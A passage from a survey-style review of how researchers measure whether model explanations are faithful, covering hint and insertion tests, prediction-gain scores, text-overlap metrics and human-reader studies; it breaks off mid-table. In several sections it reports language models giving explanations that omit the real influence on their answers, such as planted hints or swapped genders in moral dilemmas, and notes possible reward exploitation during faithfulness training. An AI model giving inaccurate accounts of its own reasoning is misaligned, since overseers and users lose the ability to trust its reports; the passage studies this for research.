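Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar", the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping", and the classifier answers "contradiction" mainly because "sleeping" is common in contradictions. The contributions of "plays", "guitar" and "sleeping" to the label might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the explanation is that nobody can play guitar while asleep, the same words might contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the text. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is then 0.65. It would be 0.99 if the contributions to the text were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

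The measure can detect when a text depends on different input words than the label does, but it doesn't account for the text's meaning. "Contradiction, because the man is sleeping next to his guitar" might depend on the right words in the right proportions and still misdescribe the decision. A text denying that "sleeping" had any influence could also score well, since the word would have to influence that denial.

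### Counting unnecessary mentions

The word-insertion test only considers insertions that change the label, so a model whose explanations mention every word has an advantage. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues proposed correlating mentions with influence, so that mentioning an irrelevant word counts against a model just as omitting an important one does. Their first version measured influence by degree, since a word can make a label less likely without changing it. A later version, Phi-CCT, treats both influence and mention as yes or no.

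*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* illustrates the idea with a question about whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did so to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful", and the researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed". The model's new explanation should mention secrecy if its answer changes, but not if the answer stays the same.

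Over many insertions, let *a* be the number that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, *b* the number that changed it and don't appear, *c* the number that appear without having changed anything, and *d* the rest. The correlation is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

If 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 15 of these 20 and 8 of the other 80, φ is about 0.62. A model that mentions all 100 would pass every word-insertion test, but its correlation counts as zero.

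Even a correlation of 1 would show only that the right words appear in the explanations. "Jordan acted secretly, but that makes no difference" counts as a mention, even though it means the word had no influence. As in the other insertion tests, the researchers choose which words to insert, and the model's usual reasons may be of a different kind.

### Planted hints and changed concepts

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to prompted language models. They added cues to a model's prompt, for example in its worked examples, to push it towards a particular answer, and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. The explanations often did not. A simple cue of this kind would be the sentence "My teacher believes the answer is A." If adding it changes the model's answer from B to A, but the explanation discusses only the question, the explanation has left out the cause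 of the change.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that these tests have become less informative as models improve, because stronger models follow such cues less often. A model that ignores the teacher's opinion has no influence to disclose, so its explanations pass whether or not they are faithful. Anthropic acknowledged in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable evaluation dedicated to faithful reasoning.

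Deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint is also a practical problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left hint tests out of their comparison in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* because the results depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

In 2025, Matton and colleagues tested explanations by changing the content of the question instead of planting cues. They used a language model to identify the concepts in a question, then changed one of them. If a patient's age goes from 45 to 70 and the model's diagnosis changes, the explanation should present age as important. A concept such as age is far closer to an ordinary reason than a random adverb is. They found explanations less faithful on ethical questions, and less faithful from larger models than from smaller ones.

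Changing one concept at a time misses combinations, as when a model takes age into account only for patients with chest pain. A model that correctly lists the important concepts may still misstate how it combines them. The method can also produce impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied it to records of breast cancer patients, and some of the altered records were medically inconsistent. If a model changes its diagnosis for a patient who couldn't exist, that is weak evidence about its reasons in real cases.

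### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can instead measure simulatability, which doesn't require checking for a particular word. In the version Chen and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, an observer reads a model's explanation of one answer, predicts the model's answers to related questions, and scores a point for each correct prediction.

The choice of related questions matters. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation gives their weights as two grams and one gram. The observer then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That also depends on the weight the model assigns to the bill, which the explanation doesn't give, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was false.

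Their score also gives credit for predictions that the observer could have made without the explanation. The false muzzle explanation from the first section fits eight out of ten pictures for exactly this reason. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore compares two predictions. A second language model, the predictor, reads the original question, the first model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the answer to the altered question once with the explanation and once without it. The normalised gain is

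gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative gain means that they lowered it. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, which is 10.8 of the 29.6 points available, or a gain of 36.5%.

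The researchers turned tables of data into yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. For the altered version of each question, they used another real record that differed in at most two features. Seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs each. One of them consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and needed a different way of forming pairs.

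All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 28% and 35%, so beyond a modest level of ability, more capable models did not give more useful explanations. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness limited the possible gain to about 78%, but the measured gain was only 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

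To test whether any sensible explanation of the same answer would help as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The altered record gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly anticipated GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but all five got it wrong when given Sonnet's.

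| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The difference is statistically clear and appears in every model family, but it is small. Explanations by an outsider that could not observe the model's internal workings provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of the gain seems to come from information that any capable model would supply, such as which features usually matter for heart disease.

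Explanations may also help partly by correcting a mistake the predictors often made without them, which was expecting an altered record to change the answer when it didn't. The three smaller predictors made this mistake in 30% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved the rate. The two stronger predictors made it less often and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. They also gained a smaller share of the improvement available to them, about 23% against roughly a third, so an explanation that helps a weak predictor may add little for a strong one.

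### Why this verdict is more favourable

Atanasova and colleagues found omissions in up to 59% of inputs, and Turpin and colleagues found explanations that left out the influence of hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reaches a more encouraging conclusion, partly because its models are newer and partly because it uses a different measure. The earlier tests look for a failure and record whether they find one. The gain in the newer paper is an average, so an explanation that names two of the three important features gets credit for those two.

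The tests also alter different kinds of input. Models have little training in presenting a rare adverb or a teacher's opinion as a reason, whereas explanations tend to mention standard reasons, such as a patient's age or an employee's salary, anyway. The same model could easily omit "blue" in one test and score well in the other without the results conflicting.

Despite the favourable average, between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which the paper defines as causing all five predictors to be wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle is clear and plausible, but it can't explain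 both choices.

Across all models, the gain was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse. On the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe complicated reasoning rather than conceal prejudice, which fits the income data better than the moral dilemmas.

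A high gain would still not prove that the explanation states the cause. Zerilli's imagined summary, which cites race for a model that actually uses criminal history, could have a high gain if the two are correlated in the records. The altered inputs come from real data, so they preserve such correlations. This makes them realistic but worse at separating the real reason from features correlated with it. All of these predictors were language models, so whether people can use explanations to predict a model's answers is a separate question.

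### Models with reasons that researchers put there

All of these tests infer faithfulness from behaviour because nobody knows the model's real reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a known reason through training or editing, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the snow. Plunkett and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models can describe complex internal processes that drive their decisions, and that training improves their descriptions.

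Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used known reasons to test the tests. They took the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" and made two altered versions of a language model. One had the false information that she is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" should therefore be a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. A good measure of faithfulness *F* should rate a model's own reason above the other version's. The score of a measure is the share of pairs for which

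*F*(own reason) > *F*(other version's reason)

so a measure that rated the explanations at random would score 0.5.

Besides CC-SHAP, they tested four measures that alter the explanation instead of the input. These apply to chain-of-thought, where the model writes its reasoning before its answer:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short.
- *Filler tokens* replaces all of it with dots.
- *Adding mistakes* inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
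- *Paraphrasing* rewords the beginning without changing its meaning.

The first three tests treat a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness, since it suggests that the model was using its reasoning. In the paraphrasing test, a large change counts against faithfulness, because rewording should not affect the answer. *CASE* (2026), a method for making chain-of-thought more faithful, still uses filler tokens and early answering for part of its evaluation.

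| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Paraphrasing was the only measure that scored above 0.5 on every task and model. Its scores were never much higher than that, and the difference from chance was statistically significant in only five of eight comparisons. On factual questions, the filler-token measure scored very well for one model and worse than chance for the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged reasoning is unlike the text the models normally process, so a changed answer may result from the unfamiliar input. No measure was significantly better than chance on questions that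 required several steps of reasoning.

Word insertion and a yes/no version of the prediction test scored almost zero, but this is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and measures with only a few possible scores tie very often. The prediction test was bound to tie often, because both altered models answer "No" and "she is a researcher" supports that answer as well as "she is a lawyer" does. Scores for the four chain-of-thought measures also fell sharply when Zaman and Srivastava converted them to yes/no versions. On factual questions, the filler-tokens score fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

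The known reasons were not completely certain either. In the main experiments, the researchers altered each model by putting the false information in its prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. To check whether an alteration had worked, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two explanations. On the factual questions, the model nearly always assigned a higher probability to the explanation that gave its supposed reason. On a task with analogies between cities and countries, it did so less than half the time, so a low score there might result from a failed alteration.

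### Whether the tests measure the same thing

If several tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues checked this with three language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains of reasoning, scored them with one test, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. They then applied the other tests to the trained model.

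One measure, by Tutek and colleagues, changes the model itself. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure raised scores on tests that altered the text or input. This happened in 24 of 30 comparisons on one set of questions and in 23 of 25 on the other. Training on the text-altering measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 comparisons, so the two kinds of measure do seem to have something in common.

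Training a model on one of the four text-altering measures improved its score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one question set and 51 of 72 on the other. Chance would give about 36. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: adding mistakes rewards a model whose answer changes when the reasoning is altered, while paraphrasing rewards one whose answer stays the same. A faithful model would need to respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in wording, and training on either measure alone teaches only one of these.

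Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is valid, because no one has a true record of the model's reasoning to compare them with. Two measures could agree because both detect faithfulness or because they share a flaw. Parcalabescu and Frank had earlier argued that many such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other.

The measures that alter the reasoning also test something narrower than their name suggests. If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, then the reasoning *influenced* the answer, but this doesn't show why the model wrote that reasoning. For example, a model that tends to agree with the teacher could write a bad argument for A and then base its answer on it.

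This uncertainty makes small differences hard to interpret. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found that quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered faithfulness by up to 3.9%, as measured by a hint test and CC-SHAP. The drop may be real, but CC-SHAP barely distinguished true reasons from false ones in most of Zaman and Srivastava's comparisons.

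### Training models to report what influenced them

A test that a computer can score can also serve as a training signal. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* does this with the question about Jordan and thousands like it. For each inserted word or hint, the researchers recorded whether it changed the model's answer. The model then wrote explanations, and each earned a reward of

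*r* = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

The training method generates 16 explanations for each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Half of the training examples contained an insertion that influenced the classifier and half did not, so always or never mentioning an insertion would earn an average reward of only 0.5. Unlike imitation of human explanations, this method rewards "Because of the word *secretly*" however odd it sounds, provided the word affected the classifier's output.

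As a simpler first step, the researchers trained Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. This ability to detect an influence when asked evidently didn't carry over to the models' ordinary explanations, in which they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

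With the reward for explanations, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words. For hints such as the teacher's opinion, the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61, but it reports the same two figures for the yes/no training on hints, so one pair may be an error. The improvement carried over to two question sets not used in training, with correlations of up to 0.69.

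It carried over much less well to other kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, reached a correlation of 0.18 on hints, which the researchers see as a sign that it had learned something general about disclosing influences. But training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Models seem mostly to learn which type of thing to report. The evidence is weakest for influences that no one thought to include in training, like the snow, and these are the ones users most need to hear about.

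The researchers looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. Explanations did not copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation can more easily avoid irrelevant words, but it also gives readers less information. The researchers also recorded the influences only once, before training, so if training changed the model's answers, the reward would be based on decisions that the model no longer makes.

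Splitting the insertions evenly between influential and irrelevant words is a good way to train, but it makes the results look better than they would on ordinary text. Suppose a model's explanations include 80% of influential words and 20% of irrelevant ones. On evenly split data, this gives a correlation of 0.6, close to the better results above. In an ordinary text where 5 words in 100 are influential, the explanations would include 4 of those and 19 of the other 95, so more than four fifths of the words given as reasons would be irrelevant.

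*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes an experiment with successive versions of the open model Olmo 3, which suggests that ordinary training also makes explanations more useful for prediction during its later stages. This is somewhat surprising given the earlier argument that those stages can favour persuasive answers over true ones, although an explanation can become both more persuasive and more informative. The researchers also propose using their gain as a training reward. The study of inserted words and hints did not include a prediction-based test, so it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to mention "secretly" would also give better explanations of its decisions about patients.

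## Scores computed from the text itself

Researchers often compute a score from the unaltered input, the label and the explanation, because altering inputs takes many extra runs of the classifier and paying people to rate explanations is slow and expensive. Most of these scores measure either how closely the explanation resembles one that a person wrote or how much information it adds to the label.

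### Similarity to a human explanation

The best-known similarity score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the explanation's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the human text. If *p*ₙ is the share of matching sequences of length *n*, then

BLEU = penalty · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^¼

where the penalty lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the human one. METEOR also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word. BERTScore compares vectors that a language model computes for the words. BARTScore, which Wang and colleagues used in their study of quantised models, measures how probable a language model finds each text given the other.

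Suppose a person explains a wolf picture with "because the animal has a long muzzle". Here is how three explanations of the wolf classifier's label compare with that text:

| Explanation | True of the classifier? | Matching words | Matching word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| because the ground is covered in snow | nearly | 2 of 7 | 1 of 6 |
| because the animal has a bushy tail | no | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
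| because the animal lacks a long muzzle | no | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |

The true reason scores worst, and the sentence that contradicts the human explanation shares the most words with it. A measure that captured meaning perfectly would detect the contradiction but still mark down the snow explanation, because snow is a different reason from the one the person gave.

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, object that word overlap can be misleadingly high or low, and that it measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They add that a trivial method such as copying the input can outscore purpose-built systems. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that if the correct label is A and the classifier predicts B, BLEU favours a text that argues for A, which does not explain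 the classifier's decision.

These scores are also weak measures of plausibility. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) compared them with human ratings of 3,566 explanations from four systems that answer questions or judge statements about images. Raters first solved the task themselves, then said whether the explanation justified the answer ("yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no"). The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average rating. Of the three datasets, VQA-X has fairly simple questions about photographs, VCR has questions about scenes from films, and e-SNLI-VE replaces the premises of e-SNLI with images.

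| Score | All | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

Even the best overall correlation, 0.293, accounts for under a tenth of the variation in ranks. The correlations are low partly because one answer can have several good explanations. If the question is whether a girl is happy, one explanation may cite her broad smile and another the goal her team has just scored. Both may be right, but they share few words. The human-written explanations used for comparison are also imperfect, since raters gave 17% of those in e-SNLI-VE a "no" or "weak no". Kayser and colleagues still used automatic scores to choose their systems' settings, because human ratings would have cost too much.

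Schlegel and colleagues suggest training new scores on human judgements of explanations. BLEURT is already trained on human ratings, though of translations, and it did no better than BERTScore overall. A score trained on people's ratings of explanations might match their judgements more closely, but it would be fitted to what they find convincing, so it would probably give the snow explanation a low score too.

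### Explanations that give away the label

Another approach measures whether an explanation helps a second model, the simulator, predict the classifier's output. The simulator predicts the label of the same input that the text explains, whereas the prediction tests described earlier used a different input. The explanation "The answer is Wolf" would therefore get a perfect score, a problem researchers call label leakage.

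Leakage is hard to avoid, because a good reason usually points to its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions. They therefore try to stop leakage from dominating the score, rather than treating it as a fault.

Their simulator is a T5 language model trained to predict the classifier's outputs. During training, they randomly hide the input *x* or the explanation *e*, so that the simulator learns to work from either alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the output *ŷ* from *e* without *x*. For the non-leaking group (*k* = 0) and the leaking group (*k* = 1), they compute

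LASₖ = (1 / *n*ₖ) Σ (correct(*ŷ* | *x*, *e*) − correct(*ŷ* | *x*))

where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and *n*ₖ is the size of the group. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Average gain |
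|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | 0.30 |
| Not leaking | 10 | 7 | 5 | −0.20 |

Over all 100 texts, accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, a gain of 0.25. LAS is (0.30 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.05, because the simulator's accuracy fell by 0.20 on the ten texts that didn't give the label away. LAS gives those ten texts as much weight as the other ninety, so one more correct prediction among them would double it to 0.10. With a leakage rate of 97%, half of the score would depend on 3% of the explanations.

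LAS detects differences that BLEU misses. On the e-SNLI task, Hase and colleagues compared two networks whose explanations had almost the same BLEU score, 19.5 and 19.4. The network that generated explanations without receiving the predicted label had a LAS of −15.8 percentage points, while the one that received the label reached 4.3, the same as human explanations. Three of the researchers also took the simulator's role on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the leakage measured by the model (0.53), but the gains from individual explanations correlated only moderately (0.29). In separate crowd ratings, people tended to prefer explanations that leaked the label, and their ratings did not follow LAS.

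### Subtracting a restatement

Some explanations merely combine the question and the answer. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a system might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use a sentence of this kind as a baseline *b* and measure what the explanation *r* adds to it. They train one evaluator to predict the label *y* from *b* alone and another to predict it from *b* and *r* together. The score is

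REV = log *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *p*(*y* | *b*)

If the baseline gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 and the explanation raises it to 0.9, REV is about 0.41. A text that repeats the baseline scores about 0, and one that lowers the probability to 0.3 scores −0.69. The measure also works for a wrong label, since a text can add new information that supports a wrong answer. On one set of commonsense questions, empty restatements scored quite high on LAS but low on REV.

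The weakness lies in the baseline, which already contains the label. If the evaluator gives the label a probability of 0.99 from *b* alone, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.01. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, raise this objection and try instead to make the evaluator ignore whatever gives the label away. Their method has three steps:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. Such a model can't follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. An attribution method identifies them.
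2. A language model rewrites those words to suit each possible label, while the correct label stays the same. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False" in an example whose label is still "True".
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that differs between them.

The score is the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*). The first probability comes from the evaluator in step 3, and the second comes from a model that reads only the input.

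Jiang and colleagues tested this on yes/no questions that come with relevant facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. A good score should be about the same for the facts with or without an added "The answer is True", and much lower for a text with no facts.

| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Gain in accuracy |
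|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Restated question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA meets both conditions. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation leaks, which leaves one of its groups empty. RORA also ranks explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, but so does the plain gain in accuracy. RORA's clear advantage is on texts that openly state the answer.

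A high score on any of these measures does not show that the classifier used the stated reason. The LAS simulator is trained on the classifier's outputs, so it could at least learn that snow predicts "Wolf". Chen and colleagues trained their evaluators on correct labels and human explanations, which would hardly ever give snow as a reason for "Wolf", so a true explanation that cites snow could score near zero. Jiang and colleagues also used correct answers, so their scores measure how well a text supports the right answer.

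In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) question whether such scores reliably measure even this support. They propose that a good score should be highest for reference explanations, respond appropriately to changes in meaning, and stay stable when the explained model gets better or worse at its task. No existing score met all three conditions on three text classification datasets. They attribute this to the pretrained models used to compute the scores, because those models' earlier training confounds the results.

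### Length, specificity and contradiction

An unclear explanation leaves readers unsure what it means, and that uncertainty is hard to compute from the text. Researchers can measure properties that often accompany clarity, but each can be misleading. Length is the easiest to measure. The loan explanation with nine variables was too long for its readers, but "because of the overall look of the image" is short and gives almost no information. A strict word limit could even encourage vagueness.

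Specificity scores usually reward unusual wording. MILAN, for example, penalised phrases that are common in general, but still produced the vague phrase "similar color patterns". Such a penalty can also count against a clear word such as "snow" because it is common. Counting how many inputs a text fits would be more informative, because a reason that applies to every photograph can't distinguish wolves from huskies. But a person or model has to decide whether the text fits each photograph, and that decision is arbitrary when the text is vague.

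Contradictions are easier to find automatically, with the kind of classifier that e-SNLI is meant to train. Kayser and colleagues used one while preparing their data, to find image–sentence pairs wrongly labelled "neutral". In a sample they checked by hand, the filter reduced the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24%, so these classifiers help but still miss many errors. They would also miss the most common flaw in the generated explanations, which was failing to justify the answer. For example, "because it's cloudy" is a poor reason for saying that the sea is not calm, but it contradicts nothing. Raters found this flaw in 23% to 26% of each system's texts, and called 7% to 14% nonsensical, as in "a man cannot be a man".

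TIGERScore covers more kinds of flaw, including errors of coherence and informativeness. It uses a language model trained to find errors in a text, without a human explanation for comparison, and subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the full-precision version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged −0.13 on e-SNLI, so at least 74% of its explanations had no detected error. A well-written explanation about the wolf's muzzle could also get a perfect score of 0.

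### Language models as judges

A more flexible option is to prompt a language model to rate explanations as a person would. Wang and colleagues compared such ratings with those of 48 native English speakers, who rated explanations of e-SNLI answers for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. The models' ratings mostly agreed with one another, especially on coherence, where agreement was generally above 0.69 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with the human ratings was weak, sometimes negative, and never statistically significant.

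The experiment could easily have missed a modest correlation, because the researchers sampled only 30 inputs and the explanations, which came from models with and without quantisation, differed only slightly in quality. However, the human raters agreed with each other fairly well (0.71 on a similar scale), so the differences were detectable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges may have relied on surface features such as fluency and length. If so, agreement between several judges is poor evidence that they are right, because they may share the same bias.

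Language models can match people better on narrower tasks. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) had GPT-4 rank the words of short texts by their importance for a given label. Its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of a researcher in language processing. However, the study compared GPT-4 with only one person, and ranking the words of a film review is simpler than judging whether an explanation deserves trust. In both studies, the language model had no access to the classifier's computation, so it could judge only how reasonable an explanation seemed.

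### Does agreement with people go with faithfulness?

Similarity scores would be more useful if explanations that match human reasons also tended to be faithful. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for this relationship in e-SNLI, using three language models and two attribution methods that each highlighted a fifth of the words. They measured agreement with the words that human annotators had marked:

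overlap = words in both selections / words in either selection

Faithfulness was measured as how often the highlighted words, with all other words removed, preserved the prediction better than random selections of the same size. Its correlation with overlap was between −0.02 and 0.03 in all six comparisons.

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that, with 351 to 493 examples in each comparison, the study could have missed a true correlation below about 0.14. The faithfulness measure is also unstable. In another of their experiments, replacing words instead of deleting them changed the result by 44 percentage points. Such noise pulls correlations towards zero, so any real relationship might be somewhat stronger than the measured correlation.

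Lu and Ma are more optimistic, and infer that an attribution method can be both faithful and plausible. They compared six methods on film reviews, spoken requests and newsgroup messages, using GPT-4's word rankings as a stand-in for human judgment. LIME and Shapley values were the most faithful overall, and on the reviews and requests their top four words overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60%.

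The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random choices of four words from these texts, which averaged only seven to nine words, would already overlap by about 45% to 54%. The correlations between full rankings were also weak. Their result on the newsgroup messages is more persuasive. Hiding the words GPT-4 had chosen reduced one classifier's confidence by 0.58, compared with 0.44 for words chosen by attention weights and 0.22 for those chosen by a gradient method. GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's weights, so the classifier must often have relied on words that a sensible outsider would expect.

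The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Lu and Ma compared methods, asking whether the more faithful ones also agree more with human reasons. Basu and Chakraborty compared individual explanations from the same method, asking whether those that agree more with human reasons are more faithful. A good attribution method may produce plausible highlights on easy tasks, while the overlap with human reasons on any single text is almost no indication of how faithful that explanation is.

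Both studies also concern highlighted words, and a sentence makes a stronger claim than a highlight does. In the earlier example of the man with the guitar, annotators and an attribution method might both highlight "sleeping", even if the classifier relied on the word alone and not on its conflict with playing guitar. The highlights would match perfectly, but a sentence giving the annotators' reason would be a false explanation of the classifier's decision.

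## Experiments with human readers

A true and clearly worded explanation is of little use if people misunderstand it, and no score computed from the text can rule that out. Researchers have therefore asked people whether they feel they understand a classifier's decision, tested them on what they read, had them predict the classifier's next output, and measured whether they make better decisions themselves. Sun calls an explanation's effect on people's goals its utility, and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. Explanation texts do well when researchers ask people how they feel about them, but less well when researchers test what people can do after reading them.

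### One refusal, as a table and as a text

Forrest and colleagues showed 39 people the loan refusal described earlier. Sixteen saw LIME's table of nine weights, and 23 saw the text that a program had built from it. Both groups answered the same seven questions.

| Question | Table readers | Text readers | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.96 | 0.399 |
| Most influential factor, correct answers | 81% | 91% | 0.622 |
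| Factors in the applicant's favour, correct answers | 90% | 64% | < 0.0001 |
| Factors against the applicant, correct answers | 93% | 83% | 0.113 |
| "The decision was close" (1 to 5, correct answer 1) | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.037 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 4.35 | 0.043 |
| Would trust a decision more with this explanation (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.35 | 0.471 |

Readers of the text felt that they understood the decision better than readers of the table did, but they were much worse at naming the factors in the applicant's favour. Table readers could find these by looking for numbers without a minus sign. The text lists all four in its last sentence, including the strange "delayed payments". Some readers may not have believed that paying late could help anyone. However, Forrest and colleagues give no results for single factors, so it is just as likely that readers had stopped paying attention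 by the last sentence.

People who read the text were better at judging whether the decision was close, probably because the text gives the totals, 81.0% against 19.0%, while people who read the table had to add up nine long decimals. A table with the two totals at the bottom might have worked just as well. Also, the answer counted as correct describes only LIME's weights, not how close the network came to granting the loan.

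With seven questions, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a *p* below about 0.007, and only the result on favourable factors would pass. Even that *p* is probably too low, because the researchers' test is valid only if all answers are independent. The 90% figure must combine several answers from each person, since no share of 16 people comes out at 90%. The sample was also unusual, as 31 of the 39 participants were men and all but four had a university degree.

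The study was small and covered only one decision, but it shows that people may feel they understand more while understanding some things less. The text was overloaded with all nine variables to keep the comparison fair, so the results don't show that tables are better than texts. Nobody saw the refusal without an explanation, so the study also doesn't show that either version raised trust. Forrest and colleagues say that a better test would ask whether the applicant should challenge the decision, because people would have to reason from the explanation instead of just finding facts in it.

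### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested comprehension on a larger scale. They wrote sets of if-then rules about the meals and medicines that suit imaginary aliens, so that participants had to rely on the rules rather than prior knowledge. Of 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and were included in the analysis. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether a recommendation was correct.

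| Change to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
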